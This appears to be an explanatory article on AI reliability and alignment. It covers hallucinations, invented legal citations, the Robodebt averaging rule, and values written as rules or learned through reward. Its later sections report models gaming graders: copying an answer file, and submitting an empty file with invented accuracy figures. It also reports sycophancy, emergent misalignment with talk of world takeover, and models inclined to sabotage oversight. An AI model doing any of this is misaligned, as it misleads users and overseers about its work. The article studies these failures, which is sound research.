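| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68 | 22 | 10 | 46 | 69 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59 | 5 | 37 | 54 | 11 |

The new version dropped questions that had become too easy, so GPT-5.5's results aren't directly comparable with the other two. In April, GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy of any model on the test, but it came third on net score because it answered nearly every question, including ones it couldn't answer correctly. Claude Fable 5.1 got more questions right than Gemini 4 Carbon but also gave more than four times as many wrong answers.

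A model can answer more questions correctly and still invent more, because answering a question and recognising when the model lacks the answer are separate abilities. Partial knowledge can make that recognition harder. In OpenAI's example, a small model that has learned no Māori can simply answer "I don't know" to a question in Māori, while a model that has learned some has to work out whether it has learned enough. Tests that reward only accuracy encourage developers to improve models' answers and neglect their ability to recognise when they lack an answer.

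Claude Fable 5.1 had a hallucination rate of 69 per cent, but only about a quarter of its definite answers were wrong, with 22 wrong answers for every 68 right ones. A low rate doesn't show that a model is useful. In September 2026, according to Artificial Analysis, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, 1 per cent, but this tiny model probably declined to answer almost every question. On the October version, Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, 4 per cent, but its net score was outside the top three, which means that it got no more than about 48 per cent of the questions right. Because the questions are deliberately hard, none of these figures shows how often a model makes things up in everyday use.

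### Invented cases in court

In 2023 two New York lawyers used ChatGPT for research in *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury claim against an airline. They cited at least six court decisions that didn't exist, including *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*. When the court and the opposing lawyers questioned the citations, they submitted supposed copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000, mainly because they had stood by the false citations instead of correcting them.

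The legal scholar Damien Charlotin collects such cases from around the world in a database, *AI Hallucination Cases*. In May 2025 it had 116 cases from 12 countries, including 20 from that month, according to the programmer Simon Willison (2025), who had hoped that the publicity around *Mata* would stop other lawyers from making the same mistake. The database had 712 cases by December 2025 and 1,455 on 17 May 2026. *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026), a blog post, gives 1,545 for 4 June, and a vendor's page gives 2,184 for 10 October. The October figure is unconfirmed, but it fits the rate of about five new cases a day between May and June.

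The count can't show how often language models invent citations, because nobody knows how many court filings lawyers and litigants prepare with them. The number of cases could rise even if the models were improving, if more people used them or more judges checked citations. The count also misses false citations that no court noticed or that no judge discussed in a decision. But Charlotin includes some cases in which AI use was never confirmed. In *Nash v. Director of Public Prosecutions*, for example, an Australian court found that a man without a lawyer had cited fictitious authorities, but it said only that he might have had help from a program like ChatGPT. Courts also take months to decide cases, so many entries are about older models.

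The database shows that the problem hasn't gone away and that a warning about made-up citations doesn't reach everyone who needs it.

### Looking things up

A search for *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines* in a database of court decisions finds nothing. A database can return the wrong record, for instance because of a typing error or because two patients called Maria Garcia share a number, but a query can't compose a new record because it only selects from those that somebody has entered. The logic program in the family example can derive statements that nobody entered, but if it has no facts about Carla's parents, its search for her grandmother fails and it returns no name.

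A database search can't identify which of the cases it finds would help a client, and a user may wrongly conclude that a decision doesn't exist when it is only missing from the collection. Many legal research tools therefore combine a search with a language model, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. The program searches a collection of documents for passages related to the question and adds them to the model's prompt. The model then writes an answer based on those passages.

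Retrieval reduces hallucinations but doesn't eliminate them. In a 2025 study by Varun Magesh and colleagues, cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), legal tools that use retrieval hallucinated in 17 to 33 per cent of their answers. GPT-4 without retrieval did so in 43 per cent of its answers to the same questions. Magesh and colleagues counted an answer as a hallucination if it was false or cited a source that didn't support it, so these rates cover much more than invented cases. The tools, from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, have changed since they were tested in 2024, and the figures may no longer describe them.

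The mistakes arose at several stages. One tool's search found a real decision, *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, and the tool relied on it to answer a question about abortion law, although the Supreme Court had overruled it in 2022. Another tool accepted a question's false premise that Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg had dissented from the ruling that legalised same-sex marriage nationwide, and added further false details. She had joined the majority.

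Kalai and colleagues add that retrieval doesn't change the incentive to guess. If a search finds nothing useful, a model that gets points only for right answers still does better by making something up than by reporting that it found nothing. Some tests now discourage such guessing. In Artificial Analysis's test of legal work, a document gets no credit if it contains a serious hallucination, even if it meets every other requirement.

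UNC Law Library mentions a new court rule that requires filers to verify that the legal authorities they cite "exist and are accurately cited". A program can check whether an authority exists by looking up the citation in a database, and Charlotin has built a program that checks references automatically. Checking accuracy is harder, because someone has to read the decision and compare it with what the filing says about it.

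## What goes wrong when values are written as rules?

A program could identify the right patient, state only true facts about her and still treat her badly. Value alignment concerns what a system pursues. In a symbolic system, people can write this down, usually as prohibitions, ranked duties or a formula to maximise.

A prohibition removes options. A hospital robot with the rule "never enter a patient's room without permission" drops every route through a patient's room it doesn't have permission to enter and chooses among the rest.

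Values can be written as ranked duties, which put options in order. In Isaac Asimov's stories, a robot must protect people from harm, obey orders unless this would harm someone, and protect itself unless this conflicts with either of the other duties. A lower duty matters only when the higher ones leave a choice open. A robot that followed these duties literally could never drive anyone to the cinema if staying at home were even slightly safer.

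*An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) describes a program that uses a formula to score each possible action. It is called Jeremy, after the utilitarian Jeremy Bentham. For each person an action affects, the user enters how pleasant the result would be, from −2 to 2, and how likely it is (0.8, 0.5 or 0.2). Jeremy multiplies the two numbers, adds up the products for everyone and recommends the action with the highest total.

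Suppose someone is deciding whether to read a colleague's embarrassing letter aloud at a party. This would very likely be very unpleasant for her, which gives −2 × 0.8 = −1.6. It would very likely be mildly pleasant for three listeners, which gives 3 × 1 × 0.8 = 2.4. The total is 0.8 and doing nothing scores 0, so Jeremy recommends reading the letter. Most ethicists reject the theory behind Jeremy because it can sacrifice one person's rights to other people's benefit, and Anderson and colleagues gave it up for that reason. The scale makes the problem worse because nothing can score below −2, so agony scores no lower than this embarrassment.

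### No vehicles in the park

In 1958 the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart discussed a rule that forbids vehicles in a park. The rule plainly covers cars, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. Terms like "vehicle" that have clear cases and an open-ended range of doubtful ones are called open-textured. Lon Fuller replied the same year with a harder example, a working army truck that local people want to put on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is certainly a vehicle, but the rule's purpose hardly seems to exclude it.

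A logic program can state the rule in one line:

```
forbidden(X)  if  vehicle(X) and in_park(X)
```

Soundness doesn't help with the bicycle, because the difficulty is deciding whether to enter vehicle(bicycle) as a premise. Defining a vehicle as anything with wheels and an engine would let in horse-drawn carts and keep out mobility scooters. A programmer can add exceptions for scooters and ambulances, but has to think of them first.

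Some programs leave vague terms for people to interpret. In 1986 Marek Sergot and colleagues translated much of the British Nationality Act into a logic program. The Act contains phrases like "good character", and the program had to rely on its user to decide whether they applied. This is reasonable for a program that advises people, but a robot acting alone would have no user to make those judgements.

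### What to do after breaking a duty

Even when every word is clear, the logic of duties can go wrong. The philosopher Roderick Chisholm pointed this out in 1963 with four statements that seem perfectly compatible:

1. Jones ought to go and help his neighbours.
2. It ought to be that, if he goes, he tells them he is coming.
3. If he doesn't go, he ought not to tell them he is coming.
4. He doesn't go.

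In standard deontic logic, the simplest logic of obligation, "it ought to be that p" means that p is true in every ideal world, where people do all that they should. Statements 1 and 2 imply that Jones ought to tell his neighbours he is coming, since in every ideal world he goes and tells them. But 3 and 4 imply that he ought not to tell them. The logic doesn't allow contradictory duties, so the four statements are inconsistent, and a classical reasoner could derive anything from them.

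Rewriting statement 3 in the form of statement 2, as "it ought to be that, if he doesn't go, he doesn't tell them", removes the contradiction but makes the statement empty. Jones goes in every ideal world, so any claim about what happens there if he doesn't go is automatically true. "It ought to be that, if he doesn't go, he burns their house down" would be true for the same reason.

Later logics instead derive Jones's duty from what happens in the best of the worlds where he stays at home. That gives the right answer, but somebody now has to rank the bad outcomes as well as describe the ideal one. The problem matters for machines because many of their duties apply only after something has gone wrong. For example, a hospital's software should never leak patient records, but if it does, it should tell the patients.

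### A principle from four cases

After their work on Jeremy, Anderson and colleagues turned to the philosopher W. D. Ross. He listed seven duties, including keeping promises and avoiding harm, any of which a stronger duty can override. Ross left conflicts between duties to intuition, but Anderson and colleagues wanted a program to learn a rule for resolving them from experts' judgements of particular cases.

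Their program, MedEthEx, handles one dilemma, in which a competent adult refuses a treatment and the doctor must either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. Three things matter: how much harm the refusal would cause, how much quality of life the patient would lose, and whether the decision is fully autonomous, meaning informed and free of pressure, irrational fear and the like. The first two have three levels each and the third has two, which gives 18 possible cases.

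Anderson and colleagues trained the program on four of these. In the first, a patient refuses a life-saving antibiotic because of long-standing religious beliefs, and the doctor should accept this. The other three patients aren't deciding fully autonomously. One has heard false rumours about a drug that would only ease some symptoms, one wrongly believes that his cancer has gone, and one is too depressed to want simple surgery that could transform his life. A method called inductive logic programming then searched for logical rules that fitted all four judgements. For decisions that aren't fully autonomous, the rules give these answers:

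| | No loss of quality of life | Some loss | Great loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No harm** | Accept | Accept (rumours) | Try again (surgery) |
| **Some harm** | Try again | Try again (cancer) | Try again |
| **Severe harm** | Try again | Try again | Try again |

The doctor should accept a fully autonomous decision in all nine cases. Nobody had written this principle down for the program, and it is short enough for a doctor to read and dispute.

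Getting the other 14 cases right is less impressive than it sounds, however. Eight of them are fully autonomous refusals with less at stake than the first patient's. If a doctor should accept a refusal that will probably kill the patient, she should clearly accept these too. The right answers came from two published bioethicists and the project's own ethicist, so the result shows that the rule reproduces their consensus. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that the program can learn only where experts agree. A person also has to decide whether each refusal is "fully autonomous", a term as open-textured as "vehicle".

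The Andersons later used a similar method for a small robot that decided when to remind a patient to take medicine and when to alert a doctor. This was also a narrow task with a few duties.

### How Eurisko's heuristic took the credit

In the late 1970s, Doug Lenat developed Eurisko, a program that used rules of thumb, or heuristics, to make discoveries and create new heuristics. Each heuristic had a numerical worth, which rose when it contributed to a valuable discovery. One heuristic that Eurisko had created soon came close to the maximum worth. When Lenat watched it closely, he found that it added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever another heuristic led to a valuable conjecture.

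This was specification gaming. The score was meant to reward heuristics that helped make discoveries, but it measured which heuristics were named on the list. The gaming required no intent, because Eurisko varied its rules and the scoring favoured whichever variant collected the most credit. A ban on false credit would not have been enough, because heuristics could alter the program's own code, including any safeguard in it. Lenat finally stopped them from altering a small part of the code.

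The Eurisko story rests on Lenat's own account, but it shows that specification gaming is older than modern machine learning and doesn't require a neural network. It can happen whenever a system searches for high scores and the score differs from its intended purpose. In trained systems, the same behavior is called reward hacking. *The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial* (LaCroix, 2022) argues that modern systems act much more flexibly than symbolic ones, but that their objectives are still hard-coded and therefore brittle. One advantage of Eurisko was that Lenat could read the offending rule once he knew where to look.

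### Robodebt

From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government used a simple program to claim back welfare payments, in a scheme that became known as Robodebt. Its central rule divided a person's income for a period, often a whole year, equally among the fortnights in that period.

The following example uses invented rates. A woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year. She then becomes a student, earns nothing and correctly claims a benefit of $500 a fortnight. The benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above $200.

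```
income for the year       13 × $2,000                     = $26,000
averaged income           $26,000 / 26                    = $1,000 a fortnight
benefit on that basis     $500 − 0.5 × ($1,000 − $200)    = $100 a fortnight
"overpayment"             13 × ($500 − $100)              = $5,200
with 10% penalty                                          = $5,720
```

She owes nothing, because the law bases the benefit on what she actually earned in each fortnight. Deanna Amato, whose court case helped end the scheme, had also worked for half a year before she began to study. The rule assumed that people's income was stable through the year. The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* reports that, among people with earnings, this was true of fewer than 3 per cent of those on youth payments and no more than 10 per cent of those on any of the other payments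 studied.

The arithmetic was valid but rested on the false premise that income was steady. Because the rule was explicit, lawyers could see the error before the scheme began. According to *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), which reproduces the official inquiry's overview, the social services department's lawyers warned in 2014 that averaging might not be lawful. The 2015 cabinet proposal avoided the problem by not mentioning averaging and falsely claiming that the way of assessing income would not change.

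People who received debt notices were much less likely to find the error, because the notices didn't explain the calculation. By late January 2017, the scheme had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76 per cent of those who had been through its online system. Some people won appeals because tribunal members ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt. But the department corrected only those cases and kept using the rule, and the tribunal didn't publish the decisions. In April 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, criticised the system's usability and transparency but found it "capable of accurately calculating the debt", as Computerworld's *Ombudsman* (2017) reported. In 2018 a law firm advised in a draft that averaging was not permissible, but the department neither had the draft completed nor acted on it.

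The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, about five years after the first legal warning, and later refunded $746 million to some 381,000 people. Because the rule was explicit, one legal argument could show that averaging was wrong for everyone with an irregular income. If a neural network had estimated the debts, critics might have had to dispute them one at a time. But finding the error didn't stop the scheme, because the officials who knew about the error were counting on the savings. Better programming alone would not have fixed the rule, since it served its designers' aim at the expense of the people it affected.

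A rule gives outsiders little protection if only the government department using it can read it. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) called for departments to open the rules behind automated decisions to independent experts, and proposed a body with the power to audit those decisions.

### Can a system be proved safe?

People can debate a published rule before anyone applies it, and they can test it thoroughly. MedEthEx has only 18 cases, so anyone can check them all. When there are too many cases to test, a proof can sometimes cover them. In 2015 Jean-Baptiste Jeannin and colleagues proved under what conditions the advice of a new aircraft collision-avoidance system would be safe. They also found situations where the system's actual advice conflicted with their theorem.

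Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose extending such guarantees to advanced AI. They argue that testing can't provide enough assurance because testers may miss a dangerous failure. In their example, OpenAI had ChatGPT evaluated for months, yet users got around its safety measures within a day of its release. They want three components instead, shown here for a self-driving car:

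| Component | What it does | For the car |
|---|---|---|
| World model | Describes mathematically what the system's actions would lead to | Models roads, weather, other drivers and the car itself |
| Safety specification | States which outcomes are acceptable | Sets limits on collisions and traffic offences |
| Verifier | Proves that the system meets the specification in the model, or limits the probability that it won't | Proves, for example, that the chance of a collision stays below a set limit |

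The AI can be a neural network that nobody understands, as long as the verifier can confirm that the network or its output meets the specification. Finding a proof of this is very hard, but Dalrymple and colleagues expect AI to do much of that work. Checking a proof may take only a few hundred lines of code.

The main objection is that even a perfect proof is only as good as the world model and the specification. Suppose the model has at most a 0.1 per cent chance of being wrong at each step. By Dalrymple and colleagues' own formula, a proof that covers 1,000 steps then guarantees safety with a probability of only 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. They concede that even a complete theory of physics wouldn't show whether a new molecule is poisonous, because that also depends on facts about human cells. People are especially hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest allowing for a range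 of human behaviour and proving safety for all of it. But if that range includes pedestrians who might jump in front of a car at any moment, it may be impossible to prove that the car is safe unless it stays parked.

They reply that an AI able to carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity would show that sufficiently accurate world models are possible. This is only partly convincing, since a dangerous plan requires predicting the results of one course of action, while a safety proof has to cover everything the system might do. Their stronger reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a formal model at least makes them explicit, so that people can examine them and a monitor can switch the car to a backup system when the assumptions no longer hold.

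The specification has the same problem as the park example. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on countless facts about the person and the situation, and people disagree about what counts as harm. A measurable stand-in for harm may work well until a powerful system optimises for it, but it can then stop tracking what it stands for, as happened in Eurisko. The difficulty is much smaller for narrow tasks, such as making a DNA synthesiser that provably can't produce certain listed pathogens. But Dalrymple and colleagues' example specification for a household robot still includes the ordinary English phrase "ensuring no harm comes to humans".

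One proposed option is to write the specification in logic but use neural networks to recognise things that are hard to define. "Never injure a person" would then be an exact rule, and a trained network would determine what counts as a person or an injury.

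## What goes wrong when values are learned?

A neural network can learn from examples what counts as an injury, and it can learn what to pursue in a similar way. In reinforcement learning, designers supply a number called the reward, and training strengthens whatever behaviour earns more of it. Designers don't have to list the exceptions in advance, but they still have to choose the reward and the training situations. If the reward is wrong, a network that learns it perfectly will pursue the wrong thing. Even if the reward is right, the network may learn to pursue something else that happened to earn the same reward in training. Researchers have demonstrated both failures in video games, using task-specific networks rather than transformers.

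### The boat race

Most people who play the boat-racing game CoastRunners try to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats. However, the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes how the company trained an agent, a program that acts in an environment, to maximise the score. The researchers had assumed that a high score would mean a well-run race.

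Instead, the agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and keep hitting three targets just as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way. Yet it scored 20 per cent more than human players on average, and more than was possible by completing the course normally.

This is reward hacking, and as with the false credit in Eurisko, it happened because the score measured the wrong thing. DeepMind (2020) traces the mistake to reward shaping, the practice of giving small rewards on the way to a goal to make the goal easier to learn. Shaping can change which behaviour earns the most unless it is "potential-based", which means that designers give every position a value, such as the distance covered so far, and reward only the change in that value. Moving from 40 to 50 earns 10 points and drifting back to 40 loses them, so a full circle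 earns nothing (leaving aside any discount for later rewards), whereas a target that reappears earns points on every lap. But this repair works only if designers can express what they want in a formula, which is much harder for most purposes than for a race.

### The coin that moved

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents with a correct reward. In the game CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which earns 10 points and is the only source of points. The training levels had many different layouts, but the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall.

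After training, the agent reached the coin reliably. When Langosco and colleagues then put the coin in random places, the agent still dodged the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralization, because the agent kept its skills in the new levels but used them for a different goal. In the training levels, going right had earned the same points as getting the coin, and it seems to have been easier to learn.

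The coin was often in the agent's path, so its success rate hardly shows the problem. In a later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent with the same kind of training got the coin in 59.13 per cent of the test levels, compared with 55.50 per cent for a baseline agent. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

More varied training helps. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2 per cent of the training levels greatly improved the result. According to *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), spreading the coins over the last fifth of the level was enough for an agent to find them anywhere. But designers first have to notice which features coincide in training, and a complicated environment has many such features.

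Sometimes training leaves no clear right answer. Langosco and colleagues also rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow diagonal line in a maze, which left open whether the colour or the shape mattered. When they then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89 per cent of the time.

### Turning preferences into a reward

Nobody can write down a formula for a good answer to an arbitrary question. Developers of language models therefore use a remedy that OpenAI had already suggested for the boat, which is to let people judge the results. Millière (2023), in *The Alignment Problem in Context*, describes the procedure in four steps:

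1. Developers collect prompts to which the model might respond badly.
2. The model writes several answers to each prompt, and paid raters compare them.
3. A separate neural network, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score that fits the raters' comparisons.
4. Reinforcement learning adjusts the language model so that it writes answers with higher scores.

Raters can say which of two answers is better much more easily than they can put a number on either. The usual way to get numbers from such choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians have used since the 1950s:

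```
P(A preferred to B)  =  1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))
loss                 =  −ln P(the answer the rater chose)
```

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers. The formula uses the same squeezing function as the units of the 1986 networks.

Suppose a user asks for comments on a business plan. Answer A points out a serious mistake, and answer B praises the plan. An untrained reward model scores A at 0.5 and B at 1.0, so its predicted probability that a rater will prefer A is 1/(1 + e^0.5), or 0.38. The rater chooses A, so the loss is −ln 0.38, or 0.97. Backpropagation then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. If the scores become 1.5 for A and 0.5 for B, the predicted probability rises to 0.73 and the loss falls to 0.31. If nine raters in ten prefer A, the difference between the scores that minimizes the average loss is ln 9, or about 2.2.

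The formula assumes that everyone's preferences fit on one scale. If half the raters strongly prefer blunt answers and the other half gentle ones, the best-fitting reward model gives both styles the same score, even though hardly any rater considers them equally good.

A reward model is also only an estimate of what raters would say, and training can exploit its mistakes. In 2022 Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI studied this by using a large reward model in place of human raters and training smaller ones on its judgements. As they optimised answers for a small model's score, that score kept rising, but the score given by the large model rose at first and then fell. Developers usually subtract a penalty from the reward if a language model's answers drift too far from what it wrote before this training, partly to limit this problem.

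### Telling people what they want to hear

If most raters had preferred the praise for the business plan, the same calculation would have trained the language model to flatter. Agreeing with users or pleasing them at the expense of accuracy is called sycophancy. In 2023 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found it in five AI assistants. When a user questioned a correct answer with words like "I don't think that's right", the assistants often apologised and changed it. One of them, Claude 1.3, wrongly admitted a mistake on 98 per cent of the questions. The researchers also found, in a large set of human comparisons, that raters were more likely to prefer an answer if it matched the user's stated views.

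In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become too flattering. The company explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the other signals that had limited sycophancy. The update had done well in OpenAI's standard tests, and users in a small trial had seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway.

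Sycophancy is more like the boat's circling than the run past the coin, because people's approval is a measurable stand-in for a helpful answer, and the model gets more approval by pleasing them.

### Writing the principles down again

One way to depend less on raters' approval is to tell the system in words what a good answer is. In 2022 Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic introduced a method called constitutional AI, which puts explicit principles back into a learned system:

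1. The model answers a request that invites a harmful response.
2. It receives a written principle, such as an instruction to choose the less harmful answer. It criticises its own answer in the light of the principle and rewrites it, and developers train it on the rewritten answers.
3. The model then writes pairs of new answers, and a language model judges which one fits a principle better.
4. These judgements replace the human comparisons about harm in training the reward model. Reinforcement learning then continues as before.

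In the original experiment, people still supplied the comparisons about helpfulness. Since 2024, OpenAI has also trained reasoning models to recall the text of its safety policies and reason about how those policies apply before answering.

The hospital robot's symbolic rule removed every forbidden route from its options. The principles in a constitution affect a language model only through training, which makes some answers more likely and others less likely. They can also stay vague, because the model has learned from a huge amount of text how people use words like "harmful". Anthropic's 2026 constitution for its Claude models relies on this. It mostly explains reasons and leaves the model to judge how to apply them, but it also includes a short list of things the model should never do.

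Anyone can read and criticise a published constitution. However, it describes the behaviour its authors wanted, and only tests can show how closely a model follows it.

### Passing the test without doing the work

Training on tasks that a program can check avoids the problem of raters favoring flattery, but the checking program can also have loopholes. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, gave 13 language models tasks that they could solve honestly but that also offered shortcuts. In one task, OpenAI's o3 had to find certain entries in a large log file, which would have taken about eight steps. It came across the grader's answer file and copied the answers in two steps.

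In another task, DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to build and evaluate a statistical model. It read the checking program, found that nothing would open the model file, and submitted an empty file along with invented accuracy figures. In its written reasoning, it described this as "prioritizing producing a valid submission given time constraints".

The rate of such exploits ranged from 0 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9 per cent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek-V3, which started from the same pretrained network as R1-Zero but learned its later behaviour mainly from example answers, had a rate of 0.6 per cent. This suggests that reinforcement learning encourages reward hacking, but doesn't prove it, because the two models' later training differed in other ways too. Closing off the shortcuts cut exploits by 87.7 per cent without making the models less successful. But models that almost never used exploits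 on the standard tasks did so more often on harder versions.

Difficulty also mattered in *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026), which tested models on 20 hard programming tasks from large public projects. Gui removed the later versions of each project, which would have contained the solution, and blocked internet access. Nearly every model still searched for the solution at some point, usually after an honest attempt had stalled. Gui argues that the models learned this habit in training environments where the solution was available. That is plausible, but he examined the models' behaviour, not their training. His definition of cheating is also broad enough to include looking through the software installed on the computer, which a programmer might do for honest reasons.

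Outside evaluators have found similar behaviour in other tests. Thaman cites reports by METR, which evaluates AI systems, that o3 engaged in reward hacking and that Claude 3.7 Sonnet did something resembling it in a preliminary evaluation. Palisade Research reported behaviour like specification gaming when reasoning models, including o1-preview and DeepSeek R1, played chess.

In Thaman's tests, 72 per cent of the exploits came with an explicit justification in the model's written reasoning. Developers who read that reasoning may therefore catch many exploits before they release a model, but a model that produces exploits has still not learned the behaviour they wanted.

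### From insecure code to general malice

A language model can also generalize far too broadly from its training. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests paired with answers that contained undisclosed security flaws. The model's answers to questions unrelated to code then sometimes expressed a wish to harm people or take over the world. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

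How often the model gave misaligned answers depends on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the rate was 20 per cent on eight questions the researchers had picked because the results were interesting, but 6 per cent on 48 questions they had fixed in advance.

Insecure code alone doesn't produce the effect. When Betley and colleagues trained a model on the same flawed code, but with users saying they needed it for a legitimate purpose such as teaching, the model did not become broadly misaligned. Giordani (2025), in *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, compared how the two sets of examples would change a model's weights and found that they often pushed the weights in unrelated or even opposite directions, although the answers were identical. What the model learns therefore depends on what the answer implies about whoever gives it. Supplying insecure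 code is dishonest if the programmer hides the flaw from a customer, but not if the code is for a lesson.

Later studies disagree about how common the effect is. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o, but only 2 of the 12 open models they tested showed it consistently, both with more than 200 billion weights. The effect also appeared late in training. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93 per cent of the coding task after 8 of 40 steps and showed no sign of it yet. In five of the seven cases where it arose, stopping training early avoided it while losing no more than 10 per cent of task performance. By contrast, all four models in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) became misaligned after training on each of three narrow datasets.

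Differences in the training data may explain part of the disagreement. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found that bad advice about health, law or car maintenance had a stronger effect than insecure code. After training on bad car advice, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank to someone who needed money quickly. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found that rewriting training examples in a different format, such as turning bad medical advice into program code, weakened the effect by 52.5 per cent on average, even though the content stayed the same.

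### A villain, or a loss of manners?

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI looked for the cause inside GPT-4o by comparing the components of its internal vectors before and after the harmful training. One component, which they called the "toxic persona", had become more active. Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar components in four open models and traced them to web texts about villains and domination. On this account, a model learns from ordinary text what villains are like, and narrow training on bad answers makes it act like one.

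Giordani instead thinks that the training wears away the good behaviour a model learned earlier. He found that a misaligned model assigned a threatening answer about the same probability as it had before it was trained to behave well. But Wang and colleagues saw the effect just as strongly in a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests. That version had little safety training to lose, so erosion can't be the whole explanation.

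Li and colleagues reject the idea that the model switches to an evil character altogether. They used the original model's vectors to measure how close each test question was to the training examples. The closer it was, the more malicious the trained model's answer tended to be, with an average correlation between distance and malice of −0.73. This pattern did not appear when they merely instructed a model to play an evil character. The persona components may still be part of the mechanism, if questions that resemble the training examples activate them more strongly. The malice scores are rough, because a language model assigned them and its ratings correlated with a person's at only about 0.6.

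It is unclear how easily developers can reverse this kind of misalignment. Wang and colleagues needed only 200 harmless examples to suppress the misalignment caused by training on insecure code. However, *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that the apparent quick recovery in its own experiments came largely from a difference in answer length. Once the lengths matched, the models could switch repeatedly between good and bad behaviour.

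Models that cheat on tests do not necessarily become malicious in general. Wang and colleagues trained a model that exploited real coding tasks and found no broad misalignment, but the model did become more deceptive and more inclined to sabotage oversight.

### Useful because it adapts

Even a model whose training went well will meet users who want it to misbehave. Millière argues that this is hard to prevent because misuse relies on the same ability that makes language models useful:

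1. A language model can take on a new task from instructions or examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights.
2. Further training changes which behaviour a prompt is likely to bring out, but it doesn't erase what the model learned from its original text, including harmful material.
3. A prompt can therefore bring harmful behaviour back in much the same way as it teaches a harmless task.
4. Making the model less responsive to prompts would block this, but it would also make the model less useful.

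Training aims can also conflict. Developers want models to be helpful, honest and harmless, but a user can phrase a harmful request in a way that makes refusal seem unkind or unhelpful. Longer prompts worsen the problem because they give the user more room to steer the model.

The trade-off in step 4 is the weakest part of the argument. Millière supports it with research suggesting that a transformer learns from its prompt by a process similar to training, but he acknowledges that most of that work used very simple models. Developers can also add protection outside the model. In 2025 Anthropic tested programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs, and reported that they cut the success rate of a large set of attacks from 86 to 4.4 per cent, while refusals of ordinary requests rose by only 0.38 percentage points. Such protection can therefore leave a model almost as useful as before, but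 some attacks still succeeded, and a determined attacker can try many times.

### What tests can establish

The great advantage of learned values over written rules is that they apply to cases nobody foresaw. A language model can immediately give a sensible answer about whether a mobility scooter may enter the park, because it has learned from text what such rules are for. It might well have noticed Robodebt's error if it had read the file of a student who had worked for half the year.

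But nobody can read a model's learned values from its weights in the way that lawyers could read Robodebt's rule. Components like the toxic persona show only part of what a model has learned. No one can yet prove that a large language model will behave well in general, so developers have to rely mainly on tests.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 conversation out of 1,000. The chance that 3,000 random test conversations will all go well is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. A clean result in 3,000 tests is therefore fairly good evidence that the true rate is below 1 in 1,000. With a million conversations a day, a rate below that could still mean hundreds of failures daily. The calculation assumes that the tests resemble real use. A million tests on CoinRun's original levels would not have revealed that the agent was ignoring the coin. A model may also recognise a test, as some models in Gui's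 experiment did, although they still cheated.

Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment as "low" in its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5. This is a developer's judgement of its own model and, unlike a proof, it can't rule out failures in situations the tests didn't cover. In August, Anthropic also published a study on automating the mitigation of alignment failures. Automation could make repairs much faster, but a person or another program has to discover the failure first.

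## How does each system fail in unfamiliar cases?

Developers can repair only the failures that somebody notices, and in an unfamiliar case a failure may look just like an ordinary answer. Doug Lenat described a program for diagnosing skin diseases that, if told about a rusty car, would conclude that the car had measles. The program would apply its rules about reddish spots correctly, but it would have no rule that a patient must be alive, because no doctor would have thought to mention it.

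Brittleness is abrupt failure just outside the cases a system was built for. Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, writes that when a case is at or beyond the boundary of an expert system's knowledge, the results are unreliable at best. Minsky (1990), in *Logical vs. Analogical or Symbolic vs. Connectionist or Neat vs. Scruffy*, explains that a rule can seem general within a narrow specialty, but exceptions multiply as the field widens. This is why robots could assemble complicated machinery in factories, where conditions hardly vary, long before they could help with housework.

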